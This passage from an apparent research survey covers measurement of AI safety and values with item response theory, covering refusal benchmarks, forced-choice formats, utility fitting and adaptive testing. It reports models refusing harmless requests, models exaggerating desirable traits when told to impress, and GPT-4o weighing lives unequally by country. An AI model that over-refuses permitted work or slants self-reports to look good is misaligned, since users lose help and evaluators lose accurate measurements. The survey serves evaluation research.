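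The first factor, refusal strictness, has three of the harmful-request benchmarks at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the harmful-request benchmarks, correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Strictness is almost uncorrelated with the second factor, truthfulness (0.01), but correlates at 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

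The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the items, the two-trait model had the best BIC. However, adding a third trait considerably improved predictions of the answers of AI models left out of the fit, while adding a fourth improved them only slightly.

The researchers acknowledge that the factor names are also open to question. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests.

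A single safety score hides the conflict between the benchmarks. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, and its score rises by ten points on each of the five harmful-request benchmarks but falls by ten on OR-Bench-Hard. The average of all eight benchmarks rises by five points, although the model may have become worse for most users. A strict model that gives many false answers can also have the same average as a lenient one that gives few.

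An average of conflicting benchmarks is also hard to estimate from a short test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then used 25 adaptively chosen items to estimate how models ranked on the full set. The estimated and full rankings had a rank correlation of 0.79, which rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusal. The reversed composite is more coherent than the original average, but it is a worse definition of safety because it measures strictness, and a model can raise its score by refusing harmless requests.

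### Factors across models and tradeoffs within one

These correlations describe differences between models, which may not resemble the tradeoffs within any one model. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, carefully trained models might be both more honest and kinder than others, even if each has to give up some kindness whenever it tells an unwelcome truth.

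An adaptive test can still use correlations across models to make a first guess about a new model, since the new model belongs to the same group. But a tester can't use the correlation of about −0.7 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones to work out how many harmless requests a particular model would refuse to avoid answering a single harmful one. To find that out, the tester has to make the model choose between refusing harmless requests and answering a harmful one.

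### Choosing between two things

The theory of such choices is older than IRT. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option has a utility that varies randomly around an average, and that people choose whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the utilities of x and y have averages μ and standard deviations s, and vary independently along bell curves, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(sₓ² + sᵧ²))

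where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 much as the logistic function does. The Bradley–Terry response model of 1952 is simpler. It gives each option a score u and sets P(x over y) = σ(uₓ − uᵧ). A lead of 1 then means winning 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 means winning 88 percent.

Both formulas depend only on differences, which causes trouble in forced-choice questionnaires, where the respondent must pick one of two statements expressing different traits. The obvious way to score them is to give a point to the trait behind each chosen statement. With 30 pairs and five traits, every respondent's scores then add up to 30. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they compare a respondent's traits only with each other. A model that holds all five values strongly and one that holds them all weakly could both score six on each. Since one score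 can rise only if another falls, the scores also correlate negatively, averaging −0.25 if their variances are equal, even when the traits themselves are unrelated.

Thurstonian IRT replaces the count with a response curve. Each statement's utility depends on its own trait, and the choice depends on which utility is higher:

P(first statement) = σ(a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ + d)

If the two discriminations are equal, this simplifies to σ(a(θ₁ − θ₂) + d). Adding 1 to both traits then changes nothing, so no number of such items can show whether the model is high on both or low on both.

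Unequal discriminations make the levels recoverable. Suppose one set of pairs gives θ₁ − θ₂ = 0 and another, in which the first trait has twice the discrimination of the second, gives 2θ₁ − θ₂ = 1. Both traits must then be 1. But this inference relies heavily on the discriminations, which are the item properties that small calibrations estimate worst. If both traits were 1 but the true ratio in the second set were 1.6, a tester who assumed a ratio of 2 would estimate both traits at 0.6, although the estimated difference between them would still be correct.

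Head-to-head items are good for measuring a tradeoff because they measure the difference between two values, but the determinant rule may select other items instead. The table compares three items at the start of a test, when honesty and kindness correlate at 0.65. All three have even odds and the same overall discrimination of 1.5 (the square root of a₁² + a₂²).

| Item | Score under the determinant rule | Variance of the difference after one answer (0.70 before) |
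|---|---|---|
| Keyed answer expresses honesty and kindness together | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Keyed answer expresses honesty alone | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Honesty against kindness | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The rule selects the item that gives no information about the difference between the traits, because the traits are positively correlated, which leaves more uncertainty about their overall level than about their difference. A tester who wants to measure a tradeoff should instead choose the item that most reduces the variance of the difference.

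Even then, θ₁ = θ₂ means only that the model is equally far above or below average on honesty and kindness, because each scale is relative to other models. It does not mean that the model gives the two values equal weight. The model is at the indifference point for a particular choice when a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ + d = 0, where d depends on the stakes in the item.

### Answering to look good

Forced choice became popular in personnel testing because it makes lying less useful. An applicant can claim to be both hardworking and friendly on a rating scale, but must choose between them when asked which describes them better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested whether the same format works on language models.

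The researchers started from a public questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9. The two models' ratings of 100 personality adjectives had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimization program then picked 30 pairs of statements about different traits with nearly equal desirability. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00. Another was "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties", both rated 1.03. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18.

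Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented people with known personalities. They answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. In one format, they rated all 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. In the other, they said which statement in each pair described them better and by how much. The effect size was the average shift between the honest and flattering answers, divided by the standard deviation of that shift across the 50 people.

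With rating scales, every model shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, and the shift was statistically significant for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, it was significant for only four. Rating scales gave most models an overall effect size above 0.5, which Okada and colleagues treat as too large to accept. Pairs reduced it for every model, usually to below 0.5. However, the estimated traits matched those of the invented people somewhat less closely with pairs. Most of the correlations were still 0.5 or more, and some of the loss may come from test length, since the paired version collected 30 answers and the rating scales 60.

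The reduction is probably less impressive than it looks. Neuroticism is the only trait on which a low score is desirable. If it is reversed and counted as calmness, each of the 30 pairs sets one desirable trait against another, or one undesirable trait against another, which is almost unavoidable when pairs are matched on desirability. A model that exaggerated all five desirable traits equally would therefore hardly change its answers, and the test would show little distortion even though the model was exaggerating a great deal.

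The recovery figures do not rule out the possibility that the test captures only the differences between traits and misses their overall level. Given the correlations between traits that Okada and colleagues built into their simulated people, a test that measured the differences perfectly and the overall level not at all would still correlate with the true traits at about 0.74. This is a serious weakness when measuring how honest a model is, but it matters much less when measuring a tradeoff between two values, because equal exaggeration of both cancels out.

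The US military has given applicants an adaptive test of this kind, the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), since 2009. It shows them pairs of similarly desirable statements and chooses each pair based on their answers so far. The scoring method behind TAPAS can also use pairs of statements about the same trait at different strengths, which helps to estimate the trait's level. For honesty, such a pair might be "I never tell white lies" and "I tell white lies only to prevent real pain". Either answer shows how strict the respondent is about honesty without bringing in a second value.

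### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 AI models which of two states of the world they would prefer, rather than asking them to describe themselves. The 500 outcomes they wrote ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and fitted Thurstone's response model, which gives every outcome an average utility and a variance.

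Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they selected pairs adaptively:

1. Ask about a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the utilities.
2. Find the unused pairs whose estimated utilities are closest together and whose outcomes have appeared in the fewest comparisons so far.
3. Ask about a random batch of these, refit the utilities and repeat.

This method resembles the usual adaptive procedure. A pair with similar utilities has nearly even odds, so it tends to have high Fisher information, and the number of earlier comparisons roughly substitutes for the standard error. Mazeika and colleagues found that choosing pairs this way predicted choices more accurately than using the same number of random pairs. Their study is the closest of these to an adaptive test of value tradeoffs, although the outcomes mix many values.

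Larger models had more orderly preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Answers chosen by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples.

To get rates of exchange, the researchers varied quantities, such as how many people from a given country a treatment saves. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

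U(N) = a · ln N + b

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the preferred good is worth exp(Δb / a) units of the other, where Δb is the difference between their b values. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

Such figures are fragile because the rate depends exponentially on the gap in b. With a = 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1. If a change of wording shrank the gap to 0.25, the rate would fall to about 1.6 to 1. The original question does not say that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so a model could treat the two options as unrelated pieces of news. In an independent rerun of the published code, GPT-4o's rate between American and Japanese lives was 6.2 to 1 with the original wording, but 1.7 to 1 when each option also said that the other group would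 die.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated highly across these versions. But most of these changes preserve the meaning of the question, while spelling out what happens to the other group changes it. A correlation across many outcomes also depends mainly on large differences, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid. It can stay high even if the small differences between similar outcomes, which determine the exchange rates, change considerably. The ranking of outcomes is therefore better supported than any particular exchange rate.

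Mazeika and colleagues found that when a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and counting such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. In other forced-choice tests, a tester looking for an indifference point could likewise treat a choice that switches outcomes when the order is reversed as a sign that the point is near.

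### Does a model have one ranking?

Fitting utilities assumes that a single ranking, plus random noise, explains the choices. Ten values make 45 pairs, but if each value has a single utility, nine differences between utilities determine all 45. An adaptive test could then infer most tradeoffs without asking about them. If the assumption fails, the tester has to measure each important tradeoff separately.

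Response models like Bradley–Terry predict that if an AI model prefers honesty to loyalty 80 percent of the time and loyalty to thrift 80 percent of the time, it will prefer honesty to thrift at least 80 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry itself predicts 94 percent. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than the absence of cycles, because preferring honesty to thrift only 60 percent of the time would violate it without creating a cycle.

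Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models, using every pair of 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and set, violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it would sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

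Their explanation is that a model may draw on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose a model follows honesty > loyalty > thrift a third of the time, loyalty > thrift > honesty another third, and thrift > honesty > loyalty the rest. It will then prefer honesty to loyalty, loyalty to thrift, and thrift to honesty, each by two to one. These preferences form a cycle, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

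A Bradley–Terry response model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. In the runaway car scenario, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for a dataset of human answers. These numbers are not reliable counts of value systems, because OLMo 3 7B also had an effective number of 4.9 for city populations, where there is a correct answer and values should not matter. In simulations, the method was also less reliable with five rankings than with four or fewer.

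Other evidence favours a single ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9 percent in every case. The preferences also passed checks for transitivity.

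The two results are compatible, because a single ranking can predict the favoured option in most pairs and still get the probabilities systematically wrong. The two studies also used different models and outcomes. One ranking may well be enough to order a model's values roughly, but estimating an exchange rate depends on the probabilities near the indifference point, where a mixture of rankings would cause the largest errors. An adaptive test should therefore include some pairs chosen at random. If it used only pairs that the assumed ranking places close together, it would seldom reveal that a supposedly weak option beats a strong one.

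Whether a model's preferences look coherent also depends on how strict the test is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse, using seven principles. Under the weaker of its two standards, a single ranking must predict the model's more likely choice in every pair. The stricter standard also requires the model to follow that ranking at least 90 percent of the time in every pair. A model that is nearly indifferent between two principles would fail the stricter standard even if its preferences were consistent, so failing it is weak evidence of incoherence. These near-ties are also the most interesting cases for a study of tradeoffs.

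### Rankings from everyday conflicts

Studies that rank a model's values often use realistic dilemmas and simply count how often each value wins. *Growth First, Care Second?* took 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit and had GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. The researchers grouped these values into four broad kinds and had three models choose between the options. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, which had the lowest winning rate of the four. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged.

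These winning rates are ipsative. Each value's overall rate is the average of its rates against the other three, so the four always average 50 percent. A low rate for connection shows that a model usually chooses something else over it, but not that the model cares less about connection than another model does. The rates also depend on the dilemmas. Security won more often and growth less often in a women's advice forum than in a careers forum, perhaps only because the stakes differed. Labeling each option with only one value also hides cases such as staying in a marriage that offers both security and connection.

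*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) instead compares how well several models follow a given set of values. The models answered open-ended questions and judged each other's answers against a written constitution, such as one about universal kindness. The judgements were analysed with a multidimensional version of Bradley–Terry, which gives each model a vector describing its disposition and each judge a vector describing which aspects it pays attention to. A model's strength according to a judge is the product of the two vectors. The analysis can therefore account for two judges disagreeing about what kindness means without treating either as noisy.

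In one experiment, Chang and colleagues combined five language models with five prompted personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one. The persona explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21 percent. Since the researchers chose personas with very different outlooks, the exact split is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, a tester who reports a model's values needs to state the system prompt, and should ideally repeat the test under several different prompts.

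A more direct way to measure several tradeoffs together is to put them in one utility function. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with fifteen sets of choices, ten of them established in economics. In some, the model divides money between people, and others involve the environment. The study describes every option in the same three quantities and estimates the utility function's weights from all the choices combined, because no single set can identify every weight. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the model trades one quantity for another, in stated units.

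This approach would be fairly easy to make adaptive. After each answer, the program would choose the option pair that most reduces the uncertainty in the ratio of interest, even if that pair comes from a different set of choices. The main risk is that a model might weigh the same quantities differently when dividing a budget than when choosing from a list. A single utility function would average over such differences, so the tester should also fit each set of choices separately where it has enough data, and check that the weights agree.

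## How many items adaptive selection has saved

Studies of adaptive tests often report that the tests need 98 or 99 percent fewer items than the full benchmark. Much of this saving doesn't come from adaptive selection, because a short test of random items also leaves out most of the benchmark. To measure what adaptive selection adds, researchers have to compare it with random selection, either at the same test length or by counting the items each needs for the same accuracy.

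*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive selection with both the full item bank and random selection on a test of medical knowledge. The bank holds 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. In simulations, adaptive selection took 58 items on average to reach a reliability of 0.9, which is 97.9 percent fewer than the full bank. Random selection took 89 items, or 96.8 percent fewer. Adaptive selection therefore needed about a third fewer items than random selection, and nearly all of the 97.9 percent saving came from the bank being much longer than that reliability requires.

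The reported percentage of items saved also depends on the benchmark's length. A random sample of 100 items estimates a score of 70 percent with a standard error of about 4.5 points whether the benchmark has 5,000 items or 50,000, but the saving is 98 percent in the first case and 99.8 percent in the second.

Random items are also a strong baseline. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with several methods of building fixed short tests, on 70 benchmarks of text, multimodal and agent tasks. On the 44 text benchmarks, estimates from a random tenth of the items differed from models' full scores by 3.2 percentage points on average. The average difference was 3.3 points for tinyBenchmarks, which uses earlier models' answers to pick representative items.

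A single random draw can still contain too many hard items. Because models tend to fail the same items, such a draw lowers every model's score, and testing more models does not average this error away. Ling, Zhong and colleagues propose a remedy called BestRand, which takes little compute. It runs a few probe models on a pool of items, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the subset on which the probe models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points without any response model, so an adaptive test ought to beat BestRand as well as a plain random draw.

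### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues compared adaptive and random selection on six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the rest, and gave short tests to the ten. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and averaged the rank correlation between the short test and the full safety score.

The table shows the results at the shortest test length at which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90. It never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table shows that benchmark's results at 3,000 items. The fixed form gives every model the same selected items. The last column is partly inferred from the correlations that random items reached at longer lengths.

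| Benchmark | Full length | Short test | Random | Fixed form | Adaptive | Random items needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 38 or fewer |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 260 or fewer |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 17 or fewer |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | about 556 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 63 or fewer |
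| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 234 or fewer |

A test can reach a correlation of 0.90 and still put every model in the wrong place. If a test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94.

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test used 5,688 fewer prompts than the full benchmark. But 38 random prompts reached 0.93, so adaptive selection saved at most 32 prompts over random selection. On HarmBench it saved none. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection had a correlation of 0.71 at 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random selection, but it hardly improved after that, and random selection overtook it well before 100 items.

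These results all come from six safety benchmarks, none of which measures a value tradeoff. AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafety score whether a model responds safely to a risky prompt, which often means refusing. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, and WMDP tests knowledge of biology.

### What the spread of discrimination explains

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive selection helps most when items differ widely in discrimination (a). If a few items discriminate well and the rest poorly, a test that selects the good ones has a large advantage over one that draws items at random. They measure the spread as the standard deviation of a divided by its mean, which is 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafety.

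The advantage on AIR-Bench disappears by about 50 items, possibly because the benchmark has a limited number of items that distinguish well between models. The adaptive test soon uses these up, while a longer random draw includes more of them by chance.

However, the spread is a poor guide to which benchmarks benefit. SimpleSafety has the smallest spread and one of the largest gains, while SafetyBench has nearly the largest spread and the worst result. Across the table's six rows, the rank correlation between the spread and the advantage over random items is about −0.3, though the comparison is crude because the tests differ in length. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleSafety and HarmBench do not fit the pattern, and they call the spread a rule of thumb.

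Their measure leaves out the items' locations. In the earlier worked example, 20 well-placed offers were worth about 45 random ones even though every offer had the same a. Something similar probably happens on SimpleSafety. Most models respond safely to most of its prompts, so random selection often picks items that every model passes, while adaptive selection avoids them.

Calibration error may explain the result on SafetyBench. SafetyBench and WMDP have the widest spreads, but they also have the fewest models, with only 19 left for calibration after setting aside ten. Small samples produce exaggerated discrimination estimates, which would widen the apparent spread and lead to poor item selection, especially in a bank of 11,435 items.

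Two results support this explanation. Random items scored with the same response model also reached 0.97 at 3,000 items, so the fault seems to lie in the choice of items, not the scoring. When Spagliardi and colleagues made the fixed form draw equally from four bands of location, its correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.91. This keeps the form from taking all its items from one part of the scale, however sharp they appear.

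### A larger comparison on refusal and truthfulness

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had more models. They calibrated items on three quarters of them and tested the remaining quarter, repeating this over 20 random splits. At each test length, they compared the selected items with 100 random sets. They used the same regression to predict full scores from both, so the differences should reflect the choice of items.

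With about ten items, adaptive selection predicted full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34 percent less error than random selection. Those items also ranked the models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The paper's headline figure, a 97 to 99 percent reduction in the number of items, is relative to the full benchmarks. It varies because the benchmarks range in length from 296 to 1,318 items.

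The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so a 34 percent reduction in error is roughly equivalent to using 1 / 0.66², or 2.3, times as many items. By this estimate, ten adaptive items were equivalent to 15 to 23 random ones. At 25 items, the reduction in error fell to between 4 and 21 percent, so 25 adaptive items were equivalent to 27 to 40 random ones. At 50 items, random selection predicted scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

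The two studies got different results on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from adaptive selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used about twice as many models for calibration, and they mainly measured error in the score rather than in the ranking. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

The advantage of adaptive selection lasted longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. At 25 items it had 22 percent less error than random selection, which needed about 55 items to match it. The square-root rule predicts 41, so the rule may understate the saving. For rankings, 25 adaptive items reached a correlation of 0.92, which took 75 to 100 random items. Beyond 100 items the methods hardly differed. The advantage probably lasts longer because the suite has over 5,000 items, so adaptive selection takes longer to use up the ones that best distinguish between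 models.

This combined score reverses OR-Bench-Hard, so models score higher for refusing harmless requests, as they do on the smaller composite described earlier. With 25 random items, the reversal alone raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. Adaptive selection without the reversal raised it only to 0.79. The definition of the score therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of items.

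These results concern refusal, excessive refusal, truthfulness and answers to sensitive health questions, not value tradeoffs.

### Fixed short forms

A tester can also choose informative items once and give them to every model. The fixed form in the table starts empty and repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. On AIR-Bench, this raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.88, and adapting the items to each model added only 0.03 more. On SimpleSafety, the fixed form's correlation was only 0.01 lower than the adaptive test's. On WMDP, however, only the adaptive test did better than random items.

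So on some benchmarks, most of the advantage over random items comes from knowing which items are good, and adapting to a model's answers adds little. Even a crude selection rule can work. Spagliardi and colleagues built another fixed form from the items on which the calibration models disagreed most. It reached 0.91 on Anthropic Red Team and 0.92 on SimpleSafety, as good as the adaptive test, but only 0.83 on AIR-Bench and 0.81 on WMDP.

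Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed forms of 25 items, one for each factor they had found. Compared with random items, these forms had 24 percent lower error for refusal strictness, 15 percent lower for truthfulness and 3 percent lower for contextual harm. On the combined score, their fixed form did better than random selection at 10 to 50 items but worse at greater lengths.

Fixed forms are also more convenient because the tester can send all the items at once, whereas an adaptive test has to wait for each answer. In Zheng and colleagues' study, an adaptive test averaged 37 items and took about eight minutes. A tester who sent 89 random items in parallel might well finish sooner. Adaptive selection helps most when models differ widely in θ, because a short fixed form cannot have many items near every model's level.

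### Rankings, scores and θ

A saving measured for rankings may not carry over to scores, or the reverse. Rankings are fairly easy to recover when models are far apart. If a short test happens to be too hard, every model's score falls by a similar amount, so their order may not change. When models are close together, rankings become harder to recover than scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models score above 95 percent. Guessing 97.5 percent for all 67 would be within 2.5 points each time, but putting them in order takes many items.

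A benchmark score is an average over every item, including items that fit the response curves badly. Randomly chosen items represent the whole benchmark fairly, so their average approaches the full score as the test grows. An adaptive test estimates θ from selected items and uses it to predict responses to the rest, so it can miss a model's unusual responses to items left out of the test. This may be one reason random selection estimates scores about as well as adaptive selection by about 50 items.

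A test of one model's values usually needs an accurate θ, because a ranking can show that a model gives up honesty more readily than nine others but not how readily. Researchers typically check θ by comparing the short test with the full bank, as the ATLAS study did for ability benchmarks. In Zheng and colleagues' test of 38 language models, the typical error in θ was 0.150 for adaptive selection and 0.174 for random selection at the same test lengths. The true gap is probably larger, because they averaged 100 random tests for each model before calculating the error, which removes much of the random variation found in a single test.

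Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This is hard to believe, because their stopping rule allowed a standard error of 0.3 and many neighbouring models were less than 0.05 apart, so chance should have swapped some of them. The simulated comparison of 58 items with 89 seems more trustworthy.

### Paying for calibration

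Adaptive tests and most selected fixed forms need calibration data, which random selection does not. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) write the total cost of testing K models as

C = C_build + C_refresh + (C_run,1 + … + C_run,K)

Here C_build is the effort of building the short test, C_refresh is the effort of keeping it up to date, and each C_run is the effort of testing one model. Measured in model answers, calibrating AIR-Bench on 82 models takes about 467,000. Each later test saves 5,688 answers compared with the full benchmark, so it takes about 82 tests to save as many answers as the calibration used. Compared with random items, each test saves at most 32 answers, so making up for the calibration takes at least 14,600 tests. For WMDP, the same calculation gives at least 237 tests. Any recalibration for newer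 models would raise these numbers.

The net saving is much larger if the answers needed for calibration already exist. Spagliardi and colleagues took their AIR-Bench answers from HELM Safety, a public collection of results, so they did not have to run the models. Zheng and colleagues used an exam bank already calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students.

Adaptive selection also saves little money when items are cheap to run. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models on all of SafetyBench and WMDP, or roughly $3.50 per model. Adaptive selection makes more sense when each answer is expensive, such as when a person has to judge it or an agent has to work for an hour to produce it, and when the tester will reuse the item bank many times. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest running the full benchmark for a one-off evaluation.

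### No measured savings on value tradeoffs

No published study appears to report how many items adaptive selection saves when measuring value tradeoffs. The catalogue that Ling, Lin and colleagues compiled up to August 2026 includes several papers on safety but has no category for values.

The closest result comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who predicted models' choices better with adaptively chosen pairs than with the same number of random pairs, which is the right baseline. But predicting choices among hundreds of outcomes is a different task from estimating one rate of exchange, and better accuracy alone does not show how many questions a tester could leave out.

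Other studies used fixed designs long enough that adaptive selection could have saved many items. Cedro and colleagues collected 500 answers for each price they estimated. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses 100 ladders of seven statements each and compares every statement with 30 reference statements in both orders, for a total of 42,000 prompts per model before any repeats. Chawla and colleagues asked about all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, also in both orders.

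Adaptive selection could save more on tradeoffs than on refusal benchmarks, even compared with random items, but the saving depends heavily on how sharply a model's choices switch as the payment changes. If the model switches cleanly at some payment, seven offers that each halve the remaining range narrow it as much as 127 evenly spaced offers or, on average, about 255 random ones. With the noisier choices in the worked example, the ratio was only 45 to 20.

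Some of that extra precision would be wasted, though, because a model's price can change so much with the wording. It would be better to use the saved questions to test more wordings.

Long designs can also be useful. *Incoherent Values?* tests whether preferences change consistently along each ladder, and an adaptive test built on the assumption that they do would skip many of the comparisons needed to check it.

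Researchers could measure the saving without asking a model any new questions, by using Cedro and colleagues' 500 answers per price. A program could hide all the answers, reveal only those an adaptive test selects, and count how many it needs to estimate the price to within 10 percent of the full-set result. Repeating this with randomly chosen offers would give the missing baseline.

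## Limiting how often items are used, and what happens when models learn them

An adaptive test that always picks the most informative item uses the same few items repeatedly. Every model starts from the same provisional θ, so every model gets the same first item. There are then only two possible second items, one for each answer, and at most four possible third items. Later in the test, items with high discrimination a are still picked over the rest, because information grows with the square of a. An item with a = 0.5 may not be the best choice at any θ, in which case the test will never use it.

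Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a pass/fail test that drew on 680 mathematics questions. One question appeared in 68 percent of the tests, while two thirds of the bank never appeared. About 100 of the unused questions were too hard for this test. When the program chose items to suit the pass mark instead of the candidate's current θ, 22 questions appeared in every test and 90 percent of the bank never appeared.

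Selecting items on information alone wastes most of the bank and makes the frequently used items easy to learn and pass on. Exam boards therefore rarely do it, according to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018).

### Exposure rate and test overlap

An item's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. Test overlap is the average share of items that two tests have in common.

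Suppose a bank has 100 items and each test uses ten. If the program uses all the items equally, each has an exposure rate of 10 percent, and two tests share one item in ten on average. Now suppose that five items appear in every test and the other 95 compete for the remaining five places. The average exposure rate is still 10 percent, but any two tests share the five fixed items and, on average, about a quarter of another one. The overlap is therefore 53 percent. Over many tests of L items from a bank of N,

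overlap = L/N + (N/L) × (variance of the exposure rates)

The first term is the lowest possible overlap, and the second is the overlap added by uneven use. The method in *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* therefore limits the variance of the exposure rates as well as their maximum. Overlap in real tests can be well above the minimum. In *CodeGENCAT* (2026), an adaptive programming test, the best selection method still had an overlap of 25 percent after five questions.

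*Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* warns that a low overall exposure rate can also hide a high rate among similar respondents. An item that appears in 20 percent of all tests may appear in nearly every test of a model whose θ is close to the item's location. This matters for language models because a developer's new model may well have a θ close to its predecessor's, and would then get many of the same items.

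### Controls and their cost in precision

The simplest control is to choose at random among the best few items. If the five best have information values between 0.48 and 0.56, this loses about 7 percent of the information per item, which one or two extra items would make up for in a test of 20. ATLAS chooses at random among the top five, except that its first item is the same for every model. In Han's simulations, random choice hardly affected precision, but the most frequently chosen items still appeared far too often.

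The Sympson-Hetter method, which dates from 1985, sets a firm cap. Each item has a number k between 0 and 1, the probability that the program actually gives the item once it has selected it. The tester finds these numbers by simulation:

1. Set k to 1 for every item, and choose a cap, such as 25 percent.
2. Simulate about 1,000 tests and record how often the program selects each item.
3. If it selects an item more often than the cap allows, set k to the cap divided by that selection rate. Otherwise leave k at 1.
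4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the highest exposure rate is close to the cap. One round is not enough, because holding back one item makes the program select others more often.

For an item that the program selects in 68 percent of tests, the first adjustment gives k = 0.25 / 0.68, or about 0.37. During a real test, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 whenever it selects this item. If the number is below 0.37, the program gives the item, and otherwise it moves on to the next best item.

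The cap does little to increase the use of neglected items, so Eggen combined it with a "progressive" method, which scores each unused item by a weighted average of its information and a random number. Most of the weight is on the random number at the start of the test, when the estimate of θ is poor anyway, and shifts to information by the end.

| Control | Average test length | Correct decisions | Highest exposure rate | Items used, of 680 |
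|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 95.1% | 68% | 226 |
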